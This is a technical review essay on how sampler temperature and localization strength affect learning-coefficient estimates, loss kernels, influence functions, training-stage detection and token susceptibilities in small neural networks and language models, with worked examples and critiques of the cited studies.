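That kind of noise does produce clusters. Before any training, the digit network's traces already grouped tightly by label, whatever the image looked like. According to the post, this happens because a random change to the output weights can raise one digit's score for every image, which affects all images with that label in the same way. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) found the same effect in *The Loss Kernel*, where ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels of its inputs perfectly.

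*Interpreting Complexity* gives every arithmetic input the same number and type of tokens, partly to avoid this problem. But the two tasks share their number tokens. The multiplications that turned up among the additions have single-digit operands and answers below 10, so they use only the tokens 0 to 9, as additions modulo 10 do. The post suggests that the network reuses part of its addition circuit for them. Noise in the weights attached to the shared tokens could have the same effect in a network with no circuits. Running the sweep on the untrained transformer would separate the two explanations, but the post doesn't report doing this.

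Using raw traces creates another problem. Suppose that each trace is a constant level m plus fluctuations of size s, and that the fluctuations of different inputs are unrelated. The cosine similarity of two such traces is m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.9 if m is three times s. Mislabelled digits would then cluster simply because their losses are all steadily high, even if the network memorized each one separately.

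The same effect could be mistaken for a change of resolution. Where the loss controls the spread of the draws, the level m shrinks like 1/τ. The fluctuations shrink more slowly, like 1/√τ, if the loss on a single input still slopes at w∗, which can happen even when the slopes cancel in the average. In that case, if m starts at 3s, raising τ a hundredfold lowers it to 0.3s and lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0.08. One large group would break up on cooling, and weaker similarities that were there all along would become visible. Subtracting each trace's average before clustering would remove this effect.

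The cluster names are also weak evidence, because they come from inspecting the plots by eye. Each input has many properties that could match a cluster, such as its answer, the length of its operands and the presence of a zero, and t-SNE can show clumps even in random data. Similar groups appeared with two other methods, but all three used the same traces. No one switched off a suspected circuit to see whether its cluster disappeared, and the post lists such experiments as future work. The post also doesn't report plateaus in the LLC, so Vaintrob's main prediction is still untested on this transformer.

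### Changing the pull instead of the temperature

Adam and colleagues replaced the raw traces with covariances. Their loss kernel is a table of the covariance between the losses on each pair of inputs, computed over the draws. Covariance does not depend on an input's average loss, which removes the problem of steadily high losses. They usually convert it to a correlation so that inputs with large fluctuations do not dominate.

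They also proved that if two tasks depend on entirely separate sets of weights, the kernel's covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other is zero. The total loss is then a sum of two parts, and the localizing pull splits in the same way, so the posterior is a product of two independent distributions. This holds at every temperature, so cooling reveals nothing about how the tasks relate when their circuits are perfectly separate.

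To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with different tokens for the two tasks, and sampled at τ = 500 and γ = 30,000. The 10,000 inputs formed one cluster for addition, one for division and a small one for divisions of zero. Covariances between tasks were close to zero. This confirms that sampling can separate two arithmetic tasks without relying on a constant level. However, separate tokens give each task some input and output weights of its own, which would partly separate the tasks even if they used the same circuits. Adam and colleagues note that they do not understand the network's mechanisms well enough to know whether the circuits are separate. They used only one temperature, so the experiment could not replicate the changes in the earlier sweep.

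They did replicate the finding about memorized examples on a larger scale. They gave 1,000 ImageNet photographs wrong labels and trained Inception-v1, an image classifier, until it had learned those labels. Losses varied about twice as much over the draws on these photographs as on normal ones. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one normal photograph, the mislabelled one had the more variable loss about 96% of the time.

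Adam and colleagues varied γ and kept τ at 20. Photographs with highly correlated losses tended to share an average colour when the pull was weak, and to belong to related categories in WordNet when it was strong. WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, such as terrier, dog, animal. The comparison included only photographs with different labels, so the label artefact cannot explain the change directly. Which relationships were visible therefore depended on a sampler setting, but that setting was the radius, not the temperature.

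In a quadratic basin, a sweep of γ would amount to a sweep of temperature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive an approximation for small displacements. With temperature included, it gives the covariance between inputs i and j as

gᵢᵀ (τH + γI)⁻¹ gⱼ,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses, H is the Hessian of the average loss and I is the identity matrix. The correlations therefore depend only on τ/γ, as the soft count does. Going from γ = 1,300 to γ = 100 at τ = 20 would then be equivalent to cooling from τ = 20 to τ = 260 at γ = 1,300. Categories would appear at the hot end and colours at the cold end. That is hard to describe as coarse structure giving way to fine structure, since the average colour of a photograph is a cruder property than the animal in it.

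When γ is large enough, the term τH hardly matters, and the correlation becomes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which does not depend on τ or γ. This would explain why the kernel stabilized between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. It would also mean that the category structure is present in the gradients at w∗ and can be found without sampling.

Sampling quality also varied across the sweep. With the step size that Adam and colleagues used, the pull removes 0.5% of a displacement per step at γ = 100 and 6.5% at γ = 1,300. In directions that the loss hardly constrains, their five chains of 1,200 steps therefore give the equivalent of about 15 independent draws at γ = 100 and about 200 at γ = 1,300. The colour groups come from the low-γ end, where estimates are noisier and the draws land furthest from the trained network and are most likely to have damaged it.

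### Influence functions at several temperatures

Kreer and colleagues use the same covariances to study which training examples affect a network's behaviour. If the losses on a training example and a test example rise and fall together over the draws, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the test example. The Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance between the two losses, and it equals the rate at which the average loss on the test example changes with the training example's weight.

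One can check this quantity by retraining the network on different data and comparing the results with the predictions. Kreer and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well the influence scores predicted the resulting losses. They repeated the measurement for τ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. When they discarded the first 100 steps of each chain, the scores predicted about equally well at all settings where the loss had levelled off.

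A thirtyfold change in temperature thus made little difference to the quality of the predictions. The result shows that different settings can give equally useful influence scores, and that poor convergence causes some of the differences between them. The structure may still have changed with temperature, because two different sets of scores can predict equally well, and the comparison did not measure which examples were related at each temperature.

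Language models were more sensitive. For Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, the best settings from a wide search gave a prediction score of 0.11. Comparing gradients gave 0.20, and EK-FAC, a standard approximation based on curvature, gave 0.22. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulties with sampling. If so, when influence scores in such a model change with temperature, the sampler could easily be the cause.

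They also found a disagreement that temperature might explain. For a photograph of a lemon, their method at τ = 10 and γ = 1,000 indicated that training on oranges helps, while EK-FAC indicated that it hurts. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. Training on oranges could help the network recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange, and their settings may have been too coarse to detect the second effect. They propose varying the settings to test this. If they are right, the correlation between lemons and oranges should turn from positive to negative as the temperature falls. Rescaling all the covariances by a common factor could not reverse the sign.

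## Stages of training measured at several settings

A temperature sweep measures one network at many settings. Researchers can also keep the settings fixed and measure many checkpoints from one training run. The two approaches are linked by a conjecture that heating a finished network takes it back through its training, so that the structure it learned last disappears first. Testing this conjecture requires well-established training stages and some idea of how they depend on τ and r.

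### How an LLC curve marks out stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the training of two small transformers. They placed a boundary between two stages wherever the curve of estimates levelled off. These plateaus occur over training time, unlike the earlier ones, which occur over temperature. They took this criterion from the competition between phases, in which the LLC jumps when one solution replaces another and stays constant in between. They expect larger models to show gradual changes separated by brief pauses.

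To find the pauses, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. The slope is zero at a peak or a trough but may not reach zero where the curve pauses on its way up, so they counted a pause as a boundary when the slope had a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on this tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the logarithmic time scale.

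### What the two transformers learned

One of the transformers was a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each of its inputs is a list of pairs (x, y), where y = t·x plus noise and the hidden vector t, called the task, differs from list to list. To predict the next y, the network has to infer t from the pairs it has seen so far. Learning a task from the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

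| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | the language model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | it uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | the regression model predicts about zero for every input |
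| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | it learns to infer the task from the context |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | it gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights shrink to zero |

Each run also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. The LLC estimate fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4.

Measurements that do not involve sampling confirmed the stages. Near the end of LM1, the language model's predictions came closest to the observed frequencies of token pairs, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Removing the position information made no difference until the start of LM2 and raised the loss afterwards. An induction head attends from a repeated token to its previous occurrence, which helps the model continue a sequence it has already seen. During LM4, two heads attended more to the earlier occurrence in random sequences containing one repeated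 token. The loss at the 500th token also fell relative to the loss at the 50th during this stage, so the model was making better use of a long context.

Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five training runs of the language model, and stages LR1 to LR5 in all five runs of the regression model. In three of the language-model runs, the last stage split into more stages. Only one of the regression model's four boundaries between stages could be detected from the largest curvature and the sum of the curvatures.

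The stage boundaries agree with changes in what the network learned partly because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes to match stages they had already found. Some changes also started early. For example, the heads of the induction circuit began to read from each other's outputs during LM2, before their attention patterns changed. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

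### What another temperature would do to the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues sampled the language model at τ = 21.7, over 3,000 times hotter than Watanabe's rule would give for a million data points. The sampler settings they list for the regression model correspond to τ and γ of about 67 each, so the loss controls the sampling in directions with curvatures above about 1. They chose hot settings because a colder sampler needs smaller steps, which require longer chains and larger batches.

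They calibrated the sampler at the end of training, using a grid of temperatures, localization strengths and step sizes. They then checked the chosen settings at some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end can make the estimates diverge earlier. They recommend the weakest localization that keeps the chain from moving to a better solution, and the largest τ that works, up to Watanabe's value.

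A sweep at one checkpoint cannot show whether the stage boundaries move, vanish or multiply. But the soft count suggests that if the pull dominates, raising τ only rescales the curve, so the peaks and troughs stay where they are. A pause on a rising curve could still vanish, because rescaling also increases its slope, which may then exceed the tolerance.

When the loss has more influence, even a peak can vanish. Suppose γ = 100 and three checkpoints have the following numbers of steep and shallow directions.

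| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of curvature 100 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Directions of curvature 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Estimate at τ = 20 | 0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Estimate at τ = 20,000 | 0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

Estimates at higher temperatures suggest that the network became simpler after checkpoint B, but those at lower temperatures suggest that it became more complex. The falls in estimated complexity during LM3, LR3 and LR4 therefore need checking at a lower temperature. There is independent evidence that the network simplified during LR3 and LR4, because its normalization weights shrank, leaving many other parameters with little effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that LM3 may involve interactions between heads.

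### Measuring one head at a time

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. George Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC, which can follow smaller changes. To estimate it, the sampler moves the weights of only one part of the network, such as a single attention head, and keeps the rest fixed. This gives each head its own LLC curve over training. Researchers can also compute the loss on only a particular kind of data.

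These refined estimates need not add up to the estimate for the whole network. If the loss is again (u + v)², with u in one head and v in another, each head has an LLC of ½ when the other is fixed. The two heads together also have an LLC of ½, because the loss depends only on the sum u + v.

This would be hard to see at high temperature. In the example, the two separate estimates sum to 0.0196 at the hotter setting, τr² = 0.01, close to the joint estimate of 0.0192. At the colder setting, τr² = 100, they sum to 0.995, about twice the joint estimate of 0.499. Comparing the sum with the joint estimate at several temperatures would therefore help identify heads that can compensate for each other. Cooling does more than rescale the measurement here, although for a quadratic loss the full curvature matrix contains the same information.

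### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case in which training replaces one known solution with another. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the regression problem, but drew the tasks from a fixed set of M vectors. A network can solve this problem with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients and works for any task. It can also memorize the M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. This second solution has a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

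When the number of tasks, M, was between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialized. The loss began to rise at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128. With 362 or more tasks, the networks stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a tradeoff between fit and complexity, in which training time plays the role of the amount of data. On this account, ridge regression comes first because it is simpler, and memorization replaces it because it fits better. The LLC estimates of networks at the end of training support this explanation. They rose with M and passed the level of ridge regression at about the M where the temporary solution began to appear.

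Two observations fit the theory less well. The estimates stopped rising once M exceeded 32, even though there were more tasks to memorize. The theory also predicts that memorization eventually dominates for every M, but this did not happen when M was 362 or more. Limited network capacity or too little training might explain this, but Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

Carroll and colleagues used τ = 30 and γ = 0.01. They swept τ and the step size for several training runs and checkpoints to find ranges of step sizes over which the estimate stayed constant, and chose the largest τ that had such a range. They did this to find reliable settings, so they did not compare stages across temperatures.

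With γ = 0.01 the matching radius is 10, far larger than a typical weight, so the pull is weak and removes only about 0.1% of a displacement over a chain of 4,000 steps. The draws stay nearby because the chain is short, and the noise moves an unconstrained parameter by only about 0.45 in that time. In a quadratic bowl, a direction would need a curvature of about 0.14 to make half its full contribution here. This effective threshold is about 400 times higher than the usual one, γ/τ. Longer chains could therefore raise the estimate at the same temperature. The constant ranges in the sweep suggest that few directions were near the effective threshold, at least in the networks where such a range was clear.

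Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC estimate during training. For some of the smaller M with a temporary ridge solution, it spiked around the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as it would if the network switched to a more complex solution. For larger M the spike was faint or missing, although the network's behaviour changed in the same way. A change of solution can therefore occur without a clear spike in the LLC estimate at τ = 30. Carroll and colleagues suspect that a general fall in the estimates late in training hid the spike. Sampling the same checkpoints at lower temperatures would show whether the choice of temperature also contributed.

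### A trough that depends on the estimator

Cai's noise-corrected variance is meant for checkpoints in the middle of training, which are usually not minima. Cai measured the five digit classifiers mentioned earlier over 100 epochs of training, with τ = 10,000. Cai set the radius r to the root-mean-square weight at each checkpoint, then repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with r at 0.5, 2 and 4 times that value. To estimate the noise, the sampler evaluated each draw on 512 batches of 64 images.

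At the main radius, the corrected variance fell by 86% to 88% in every run, reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance does not show this minimum because of noise. Between epochs 40 and 100 it fell by 242, as the noise shrank by about 290 while the corrected variance rose by about 48. Noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 (as noted above), and 59% at epoch 100.

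| r as a multiple of the typical weight | Corrected, epoch 1 | Corrected, epoch 40 | Corrected, epoch 100 | Runs with a late rise | Uncorrected change, epochs 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | 5 of 5 | −346 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | 5 of 5 | −242 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | 5 of 5 | −8 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | 4 of 5 | +76 |

The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius. Only three epochs were measured at the other radii, too few to tell whether the trough came at a different time there. The radius can change the apparent course of training. In the last column, the uncorrected variance fell late in training at small radii but rose, on average, at the largest.

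The average form was negative until epoch 8 and then rose without a trough, from 253 at epoch 40 to 373 at epoch 100. A researcher who placed stage boundaries at turning points would find one near epoch 40 with the corrected variance but not with the average form, although both estimate the same LLC in the cold limit.

The difference between the two forms also indicates how the average form would change with temperature. If the sampling is accurate, the average form's slope against log τ is 73 at epoch 40 and 145 at epoch 100, so raising τ by 10% would add about 7 to the earlier estimate and 14 to the later one. Neither checkpoint is on a temperature plateau, and the apparent growth in complexity between them depends on the temperature used.

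### Why the radius is part of the measurement

A short derivation for the tilted plane, Cai's example of a loss with no curvature, shows how the radius enters. Let the loss be L(w∗) + g·x, where x is the displacement from the checkpoint and g is a constant gradient. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp( −τg·x − |x|²/(2r²) ).

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with mean −τr²g and variance r² in every direction. The average loss of the draws is therefore τr²|g|² below the loss at the checkpoint. Multiplying this change by τ gives the average form, −τ²r²|g|². The loss varies only along g, with variance r²|g|², and multiplying that variance by τ² gives the variance form, +τ²r²|g|².

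With τ = 10,000, |g| = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the two forms give −25 and +25. Doubling either the radius r or τ changes them to −100 and +100. Correcting for batch noise does not remove this dependence, because the slope produces a real variation in the loss.

In the digit classifiers at epoch 40, each doubling of the radius multiplied the corrected variance by between 1.8 and 2.8, rather than the 4 that a constant slope would give, so slope did not account for all of the variance. But when Cai removed the linear part of the loss, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. At the main radius, the variance of the linear part fell by 167 between epochs 40 and 100, and the variance of the remainder fell by 65. The total rose only because the covariance term between them rose by 280. Cai therefore treats the trough as a property of the measurement at a given radius, not as a change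 in curvature or in the LLC.

The average rise at the main radius could also come from growth in the weights, because r is tied to their size. Judging by the values at epoch 40, an 18% increase in the typical weight by epoch 100 would be enough to produce the whole rise. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute r at every checkpoint would separate this effect from a change in the loss.

### Grokking at a fixed temperature

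Researchers can identify grokking without the LLC, by the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks the LLC estimate through this jump in two-layer networks with a squaring activation, which learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of all pairs. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The paper interprets this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one.

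Every measurement used τ = 30 and γ = 5, with three chains of 600 draws each. The only calibration was to keep these settings fixed. According to the paper, the size of the estimates is meaningful only up to an unknown scale.

Fixed settings make the estimates comparable, but the estimate can still fall when the LLC does not. In a quadratic bowl at these settings, directions with curvature well below about 0.17 add little to the estimate. If a direction's curvature drops from 1 to 0.01, its contribution to the estimate falls from 0.43 to 0.03, while its contribution to the LLC stays at ½. The networks were trained with weight decay, which could flatten directions in this way by shrinking the weights.

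The paper's comparison with the sum of the curvatures is compatible with this. Both measures peaked before the jump in accuracy and then fell, but later the sum of the curvatures rose while the LLC estimate kept falling. This could happen if a few steep directions became steeper while many others became too flat to contribute much to the estimate at the temperature used. At the colder setting of τ = 3,000, the direction of curvature 0.01 would again contribute 0.43 to the estimate, so a measurement there could test whether the LLC had really fallen.

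The formulas the paper derives for the LLC do not predict the fall. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a general solution gives 80,896, and the one for a memorizing solution gives at most 27,136. The comparison is imperfect because the memorizing formula assumes a frozen first layer, whereas the sampler moves all the weights. The paper notes that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct hidden units, but the general solution would have to use 343 or fewer for its value to drop below 27,136. The experiments confirmed that the final estimate grows linearly with p and with the number of hidden units, but the evidence that complexity falls during grokking comes from estimates at a single temperature.

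### Would heating a finished network bring back an earlier stage?

According to the free-energy formula, heating can restore an earlier solution only if the later one has a lower loss and a higher LLC. Heating might therefore move a regression network that has memorized its tasks back towards ridge regression. If the LLC really fell when its estimates did, heating should not return a grokked network to memorization or undo stages LM3, LR3 or LR4. Heating would not reverse training in Vaintrob's account of modular addition either, because memorized pairs appear first during training and also disappear first during heating.

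The experiments above leave the question open, because they follow checkpoints at fixed settings or vary the settings only for calibration or at a few checkpoints. The networks of Carroll and colleagues would suit a direct test, since the two solutions they learn have exact formulas. One could sample around a finished network trained on 64 tasks at lower and lower τ and compare the draws' predictions with each formula. If the draws return to ridge regression, their loss should fall on new tasks and rise on the training tasks. If sampling only damages the network, both losses would probably rise. Networks trained on only four tasks, which went straight to memorization, could serve as a control. The pull toward the finished network would have to be weak enough for the draws to reach the ridge solution, which may be far away.

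In the language model, one could check whether heating removes in-context learning first, then common sequences, and token pairs last. This order alone would be weak evidence that heating restores earlier stages of training, because an induction circuit needs heads in two layers to work together, so almost any noise might break it before it breaks simple token pairs. A better test would compare each heated network with an earlier checkpoint and with a copy of the finished network damaged by random noise, both with the same average loss as the heated network. If heating restores an earlier stage, the tokens the heated network fails on should match the checkpoint's more closely than the randomly damaged copy's do.

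## Word patterns and token clusters in language models

Testing whether raising the sampling temperature of a language model removes rare patterns before common ones requires a list of the patterns in its training text and the size of each. Chen and Murfet derive such a list from the probabilities of the text, without using a network. They call the patterns modes, and their theorem about modes is the main argument for treating temperature as a resolution setting in language models.

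### Splitting text into modes

The probability of a context x, a run of k tokens, is q(x), and the probability that y comes next is q(y|x). These probabilities form a table with a column for every context, a row for every continuation, and q(y|x)√q(x) in each cell. Singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode combines one weighting of the contexts with one weighting of the continuations, and its singular value measures its size.

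The easiest mode to calculate is a fixed word pair. Suppose that "Aires" always follows "Buenos" and never follows anything else. The column for "Buenos" and the row for "Aires" then share their only nonzero entry, √q(x). The pair is therefore a mode on its own, with singular value √q(x), the square root of the pair's probability. This is 0.01 for a pair that occurs once in 10,000 positions and 0.001 for one that occurs once in a million.

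If a continuation y always follows each context in some set and never follows any other context, the set forms one mode, whose singular value is the square root of the total probability of y. Chen and Murfet's formula for this case has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts. This factor cannot be right in general, because the squared singular values of the table add up to at most 1.

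Most modes are less tidy. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three equally common contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If both are equally likely after the third, the larger mode has singular value 0.71 and captures what all three contexts share, which is that one of these two continuations comes next. The smaller mode has singular value 0.58 and contrasts capitalized words with new lines, so the third context has no weight in it.

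Chen and Murfet also decomposed tables from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. One mode predicts "to" after contexts such as "in response" and "in order", and another predicts a closing bracket after "(ii". However, they left out the factor √q(x), so rare contexts counted as much as common ones. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46, roughly the square root of the number of contexts that contribute to it (about 2,100). These tables show that modes can be readable, but their singular values aren't the ones the theory uses.

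### The effective distribution

To simplify the text, Chen and Murfet drop every mode below some cutoff and look for the probability distribution closest to q, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those built from the remaining modes. They call this the effective distribution, written here as q′. In the full-stop example, dropping the smaller mode keeps the general rule but removes the distinction between contexts, so capitals and new lines are equally likely after every full stop.

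The definition fails for fixed pairs such as "Buenos Aires". Without the mode for that pair, the remaining modes give zero probability to every word that could follow "Buenos", so they don't define a probability distribution. One possible fix is to have q′ predict ordinary word frequencies after "Buenos".

Chen and Murfet hope that the effective distribution will also explain why LLC estimates behave sensibly at checkpoints that are not minima of the loss. Such a checkpoint may still be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the network has already learned.

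### The insensitivity theorem

Let L be the loss on the real text and L′ the loss on the effective distribution. The theorem limits how much the LLC estimate changes if the sampler uses L′ in place of L. It has two conditions, which must hold at all the parameter settings that the sampler visits:

| Σ (q(x,y) − q′(x,y)) ∇log p(y|x,w) | < A

| Σ (q(x,y) − q′(x,y)) log p(y|x,w) | < B

The sums run over all contexts and continuations, and p(y|x,w) is the network's prediction. The A condition, gradient insensitivity, requires the gradients of L and L′ to differ by less than A. The B condition, log-probability insensitivity, requires the losses to differ by less than B. Chen and Murfet summarize gradient insensitivity as "can't learn", because a network with no capacity left for more word pairs has little gradient towards learning them.

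The proof runs two SGLD chains from w∗ with identical random noise, one on each loss. At every step of size η, the difference in gradients pushes the chains apart by at most ητA/2. The localizing pull closes a fraction ηγ/2 of the gap between them. The loss may reopen a fraction ητM/2, where M limits how quickly the gradient changes with w. The gap therefore never exceeds A/(γ/τ − M). If the loss has slope at most Q, the losses at the two chains' positions differ by at most Q times the gap. Adding the difference between L and L′, at the draws and at w∗, and multiplying by τ gives

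shift in the LLC estimate < τQA/(γ/τ − M) + 2τB.

This version assumes a constant step size and omits small terms that vanish for large batches and data sets. With τ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10, M = 10 and A = B = 0.01, the first part is 0.05 and the second is 0.2, so the estimate can shift by at most 0.25. A single direction on the threshold also contributes 0.25 to the soft count.

Both parts of the bound grow with τ. The table keeps the other settings fixed.

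| τ | Largest shift if A = B = 0.01 | Largest A = B that keeps the shift within 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Temperature acts as a cutoff on rare patterns, because q′ must retain rarer ones to keep the same guarantee at a colder setting. Suppose a network predicts some fixed pairs almost perfectly and assigns log-probabilities of about −10 to the words q′ would put in their place. Dropping the pairs then changes the loss by about 10 times their combined probability. With B = 0.023, q′ can drop pairs that together make up 0.23% of the text, but with B = 0.003 only 0.03%.

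### From a guarantee to a microscope

A bound of this kind guarantees that a high-temperature estimate is insensitive to sufficiently rare patterns, but a large bound at low temperature doesn't mean that the estimate is sensitive to them.

In a simple lookup-table model, each context x occurs with probability q(x) and has one parameter, the log-odds between two equally likely continuations. The loss has curvature q(x)/4 in that parameter, because a context affects the average loss only as often as it occurs. By the soft count, a context makes at least half of its full contribution if q(x) exceeds 4γ/τ. With γ = 1, this cutoff is one position in 2,500 at τ = 10⁴ and one in 250,000 at τ = 10⁶. Raising τ a hundredfold lowers the probability cutoff a hundredfold and the singular-value cutoff tenfold.

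Cooling brings rarer patterns into the estimate when every pattern has its own parameter. In a transformer, thousands of patterns share the same weights, and a rare pattern may depend on a steep direction that common patterns also use.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The bound requires M to be at least the largest curvature in the region and below γ/τ, which is 30 at the settings Chen and Murfet give for Pythia-6.9B. They found no published curvature figures for large transformers, but they cite a small image classifier, a ResNet with 270,000 parameters, whose largest curvature was about 150. They suggest halving τ and doubling γ, which raises the limit to 120, still too low for the ResNet.

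This requirement also makes the theorem weaker support for a resolution setting. The soft count's threshold is γ/τ, so the theorem covers only regions where the pull exceeds the loss in every direction. Changing the temperature in such a region may do little more than rescale the estimate.

However, the requirement is stricter than necessary, because positive curvature draws the two chains together and only negative curvature drives them apart. If the steps are small enough, the same proof works with M replaced by the size of the most negative curvature. In a region without negative curvature, the worked example would give a limit of 0.23, whatever the top curvature. The ResNet's top curvature would then be no obstacle, but applying the bound to a language model would still require a figure for the negative curvature around it.

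Chen and Murfet base Q on training runs of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, in which the gradient's size stayed below 10 apart from rare spikes. A sampler visits networks that training never passed through, and these could have larger gradients.

The values of A and B are harder to defend, because Chen and Murfet don't measure either. The proof doesn't use the singular value decomposition and would hold for any q′ that satisfied the two conditions. Its connection to modes depends on the expectation that dropping small modes leaves A and B small. For B, Chen and Murfet argue that any one long sequence is extremely improbable. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and at least one bit of unpredictability per token, their argument applies only to contexts of more than 33 tokens. But they treat every dropped mode as a fixed pair. In real text, one token can follow millions of different contexts,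 so the dropped patterns may be common in total even if each sequence is rare.

The paper does not include a temperature sweep to test the theorem. One could run such a test by planting word pairs with known probabilities in a training text, training a transformer on that text, and checking whether the pairs begin to affect the LLC estimate in order of probability as τ rises.

### Susceptibilities

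Researchers have instead studied patterns in language models by measuring susceptibility, a related quantity that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics in *Structural Inference*. In a magnet, susceptibility is the change in magnetization per unit of applied field. In a language model, a small change in the data plays the role of the field, and the response is a change in how tightly the data constrain one component of the network, such as an attention head.

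Let φ(w) be the rise in loss when only the component's weights move. Mix a small fraction h of some other data into the training distribution, and let ΔL be the loss on the other data minus the loss on the original. Each draw's weight in the posterior then changes by a factor proportional to exp(−τhΔL), so draws that do badly on the new data become rarer. If these draws also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Dividing the rate of change by τ gives

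susceptibility = −Cov( φ, ΔL ),

where the covariance is over draws from the original localized posterior. One sampling run therefore predicts the effect of any small change in the data. If the new data consist of a single token y in a context x, then ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues is the same covariance with the loss on another example in place of φ.

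In a quadratic bowl, one can work out what temperature does to a susceptibility. Take a direction along which the average loss has curvature μ and the token's loss has curvature μ + κ. Its contribution to the covariance form is

−½ μκ / (τμ + γ)².

At τ = 0 the steepest directions dominate, because μ appears only in the numerator. Raising τ from 0 to 3 at γ = 300 shrinks the contribution of a direction with μ = 1,000 by a factor of 121, but that of a direction with μ = 10 by only 1.21. Cooling therefore changes the relative weights of the directions in a susceptibility as well as its scale, so two tokens that look alike at high temperature could look different at a lower one.

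Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the attention-only language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, with τ = 30 and γ = 300. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections, recorded one susceptibility per attention head for each token, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The largest component separated the starts of words from their ends. It was nearly the same for every head and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but in all four training runs they examined, it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others.

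Part of the dominant component may come from their estimator. It averages φ over draws in which only one head moves, but averages ΔL over separate draws in which all the weights move. The result is an ordinary covariance plus an extra term. If moving every weight damages predictions much more than moving one head, the extra term is nearly the same list of token values for every head, up to a scale factor. That alone would produce a component uniform across heads. The induction component is better evidence of specialized structure because it distinguishes heads.

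### Token clusters in Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and computed 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per component. They used τ = 3 and γ = 300, and ran four chains of 100 draws each with 55 steps between draws.

Modes give a reason to expect these lists of 32 numbers to form clusters. Gordon and colleagues prove that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes. The weights depend only on the text and measure how much each mode explains why token y follows context x. Two tokens should therefore have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a mode that the network has not learned.

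To find clusters, Gordon and colleagues rescaled each component to equal variance and subtracted each token's average over the components, which removes the part common to all components. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, then started random walks from randomly chosen tokens to find groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They rejected groups of fewer than 20 tokens.

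This produced 510 clusters. The asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and another when it marks emphasis. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into different clusters, even though they are often the same character. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign. Others capture fixed phrases, such as "lot" after "a", much like the pairs in the theory. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, a single description covered more than 90% of the tokens.

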